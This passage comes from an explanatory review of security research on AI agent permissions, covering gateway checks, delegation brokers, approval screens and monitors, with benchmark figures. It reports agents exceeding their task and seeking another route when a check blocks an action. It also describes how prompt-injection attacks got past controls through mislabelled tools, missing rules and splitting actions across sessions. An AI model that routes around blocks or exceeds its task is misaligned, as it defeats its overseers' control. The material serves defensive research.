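| AgentDojo, sending data out | 75–100%, depending on the domain | 0% |
| AgentDojo, destroying data | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| AgentDojo, manipulating records | 90.5% | 12.1% |

The 100% figures come from the test method, which counts every prepared attack as successful unless the checks block it. The first two rows differ because stealing data took two actions, which a pair rule could catch, while the direct harms that got through took only one action, which the agent had permission for. To stop these harms, software would have to examine the details of the call, such as the recipient or the amount, and the Agentic Principal Chain deliberately leaves that to other tools.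 With Ana's flight, the Chain would check that the agent may book but not that the price is under $900.

The 0% success rate for data-stealing attacks depends on the rules being complete. When Muruaga removed one forbidden pair, 39.9% of those attacks succeeded. Wrong labels also let attacks through. The stealthy attacks that succeeded used two tools that send data out but were labelled in the test as writing data. With the right label, the existing rule would have blocked them. In AgentDojo, 18 of 609 attacks succeeded. Fourteen used the same type of action as the user's real task, such as creating a calendar event, and the other four exploited a pair that the rules did not forbid.

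Muruaga wrote rules for each benchmark and corrected invalid ones before the final runs, so the zeros don't show how well an operator's first attempt would work. Muruaga also wrote 23 further attacks. The checks stopped every prohibited variant except one split across two sessions, a case the design doesn't cover.

The checks also stopped legitimate work. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 949 AgentDojo cases, task success fell by 13.9 percentage points when the gateway refused every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated user approved those actions. With simulated approval, the loss ranged from 13 points for workplace messaging to none for travel.

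Speed is less of a problem. On an idle computer, a check took 0.05 milliseconds at the median and 0.24 milliseconds at the 99th percentile. These times don't include network delays, fetching a policy from another machine or writing to log storage. A real gateway has to finish the log entry before it allows the action, so it would be slower.

*Bounded Agents* also compares its system with *Progent* (2025), which checks each tool call and its arguments against a list of rules and blocks calls that match none of them. Because Progent's rules cover arguments, they could include Ana's $900 limit. The comparison used hand-written Progent policies and an earlier version of its software. Neither system let an attack succeed. Progent's task completion rate was on average 1.6 percentage points higher in the two domains compared, within the two-point margin that Muruaga had set for calling the systems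 equivalent.

The newer design therefore showed no advantage for a single agent. The argument for it depends on delegation, and the main evidence there is 99 test scenarios with chains of two to eight handoffs. All 99 gave the expected result, but this mostly confirms that the software follows its own rules.

### Do mature components work together?

In *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) ask whether existing identity and permission technology would contain a sub-agent whose model an attacker fully controls. They consider four threats: an agent misusing its legitimate access, a stolen token, an agent gaining permissions beyond its task, and a compromised sub-agent with too much access. They derive eight requirements from these threats, including narrowing permissions at every handoff, quick revocation, and making access decisions outside the model.

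They examined four widely used systems. They ran a scripted agent in LangGraph to see whether its tool calls went through, inspected the code that runs tools in CrewAI and AutoGen, and read the July 2026 authorisation specification for MCP. By default, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen met none of the eight requirements. None of the three is presented as an authorisation system, so developers have to add the controls themselves. MCP partly protected against stolen tokens, because each token works at only one server, but it had no rule for narrowing authority between agents.

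They also compared nine standards with the requirements. Each covers a different part, as four of their columns show:

| | Traceable to a person | Can only narrow | Tied to its holder | Keys change automatically |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token exchange | Yes | Partly | No | No |
| SPIFFE | Partly | No | Yes | Yes |
| Macaroons, Biscuit | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |

The researchers found no standard that specifies how to combine these at each handoff. The ratings are their own interpretations and aren't fully consistent, as their two assessments of MCP disagree on revocation, logging and key changes.

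Dantuluri and Sundi wrote a broker of about 160 lines to show that the parts can work together. At each handoff, it issues a new, narrower, short-lived token tied to the receiving program, and it checks every tool call. It blocked their examples of all four threats, resisted 11 attacks on its own design and accepted none of 200,000 forged tokens. In a simulated system with 8,100 possible actions, a compromised sub-agent could take all of them with an ordinary shared credential, but only 1.5 on average with the broker. The 1.5 average reflects how small the researchers made the subtasks.

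A stolen token still worked if the attacker could also impersonate the program it belonged to. The broker's success against the first threat also needs careful interpretation, because its checks on signatures, revocation, the holder and the token's limits would not reveal an agent misusing access within those limits.

The broker issues and verifies every token with one secret, so the tests give little evidence about a trip that involves several companies. The tests also didn't use a live model or connect the broker to any of the four systems. Dantuluri and Sundi work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles, and they haven't released the broker's code.

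Even when each component works correctly, a limit can disappear between two of them. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a user who lets an agent send one summary to Alice. The policy records this correctly, but the credential made from it says only that the agent may send mail. The mail service checks the credential, finds it valid and would deliver any document to anyone. Zhou and Zhang's condition for preventing this is:

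```
effects the installed controls allow  ⊆  effects the approved policy allows
```

Software can test the condition only if it has an accurate description of what each tool does. Zhou and Zhang propose "effect contracts", which would list the data a tool may read, the recipients it may contact and the changes it may make. Somebody would have to keep these contracts up to date, because a tool could start forwarding data to another company without changing its name or inputs.

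### A person as the check

Some decisions go to the user because no rule settles them. The user then needs to know where the data came from as well as what the agent will do next. Suppose an agent asks Ana for permission to send `trip-summary.pdf` to a conference organiser she has approved. The request looks harmless, but an agent may have built the file from her calendar several steps earlier and included her medical appointment.

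*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) presents an approval screen for such cases, the Cumulative Consent Ledger. A trusted monitor tracks which files came from which sources. The screen quotes the user's original restriction and shows the combined effect of the pending action and the earlier steps, with links to the evidence, but doesn't give a verdict.

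Eighty unpaid volunteers tested four screens, 20 people on each. Everyone made 12 decisions, half of them about requests that broke the user's restriction.

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, restriction and full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
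| Consent Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The last two screens, the log and the ledger, contained the same facts, so comparing them shows the effect of layout alone. After adjustment, people using the ledger approved unsafe requests 7.9 percentage points less often, but the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points less to 3.8 points more, so the ledger may have made no difference. The evidence for showing people more information is stronger than the evidence for this layout. People decided about five seconds faster with the ledger than with the log. The study wasn't preregistered, and real users, who see far fewer bad requests, may pay less attention than the participants did.

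Hossain and colleagues also let the monitor block actions without asking anyone. They tested two small models, each in 120 runs under attack. The number of runs with an unauthorised effect fell from 52 to 6 for one model and from 58 to 7 for the other. Each model completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate runs. When the monitor received only part of the event record and failed closed, blocking whenever it was unsure, completion of legitimate work fell to 76.7%, compared with 83% and 88% for the two models with complete records.

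*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested whether people could avoid repeated questions by setting rules in advance. The study had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond the task. People who approved every action individually blocked 59.6% of these, and people who saw only the requests that a model had flagged blocked 53.9%. The model had flagged all seven, so the ones that got through in that group had been approved by a person.

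People who wrote their own rules blocked only about 40% of unrequested actions. They chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Some of the approved actions may have been welcome. Of the 34 people who reviewed everything, 30 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, but only 11 let it buy a $25 lounge pass.

Approval can also become a habit. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts, though most of those prompts are probably for safe commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported file incidents. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't explain what the command would do. A gateway can prove that Ana clicked "approve" for a particular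 fare, but not that she read the conditions.

### What passes every check

An agent can stay within its permissions and still do the wrong thing, as the flight agent would if it bought Ana a ticket for the wrong date. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described agents that stayed within their permissions but went beyond the task. Agents also look for another route when a check blocks an action, so the block doesn't necessarily end the attempt.

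More detailed checks can reduce this gap. The monitor in *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) looks for protected data inside each tool call's arguments, which the Agentic Principal Chain doesn't do. It can recognise exact values and certain registered transformations of them, but can miss a paraphrase. It would probably catch Ana's passport number but not a sentence implying she has had surgery.

Checking each step also doesn't show whether the agent could have chosen a better plan. Zhou and Zhang describe two ways to produce a report, one that runs on the user's computer and one that sends a larger dataset to an outside service. The second plan may need every permission it requests, so a monitor could approve them all without anyone noticing that the first plan needed less. They suggest that agents compare plans that would do the job before requesting permissions.

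Harm can also build up over several sessions. The Agentic Principal Chain starts a new history for each session, so an agent could read a file in one and send its contents in the next without completing a forbidden pair of actions. A longer record helps only if a monitor can interpret it. In *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (2026), a model that judged each session separately caught 14 of 26 attacks, and one that read the full log caught 13. Some warning signs were easier to miss in the full log. The best single method caught 19, and five attacks escaped all the model-based methods.

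Incomplete rules are a problem even for software with formal proofs. *Agenra* (2026) has machine-checked proofs for the functions in its core, but it can't enforce a requirement missing from its policy. Similarly, the system in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) enforces the limits an operator has written and shows their effects, but a person is still responsible for choosing them.

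Finally, somebody could take over the monitor or supply it with false information. *Bounded Agents* assumes that attackers can't compromise the gateway, its signing keys or its log, and *Agent-ZTA* assumes authentic delegation records. An attacker who controlled the gateway could approve anything for every agent behind it. In Agenra's case, the monitor can follow its rules correctly and still send the message to the wrong person if an attacker has changed an address in a trusted directory. Each entry in the Agentic Principal Chain's log contains a fingerprint of the one before, which exposes changes in the middle, but someone with access could delete the latest entries without breaking the chain. The operator has to prevent this with storage that doesn't allow deletion, or detect it by regularly publishing the latest fingerprint somewhere else.
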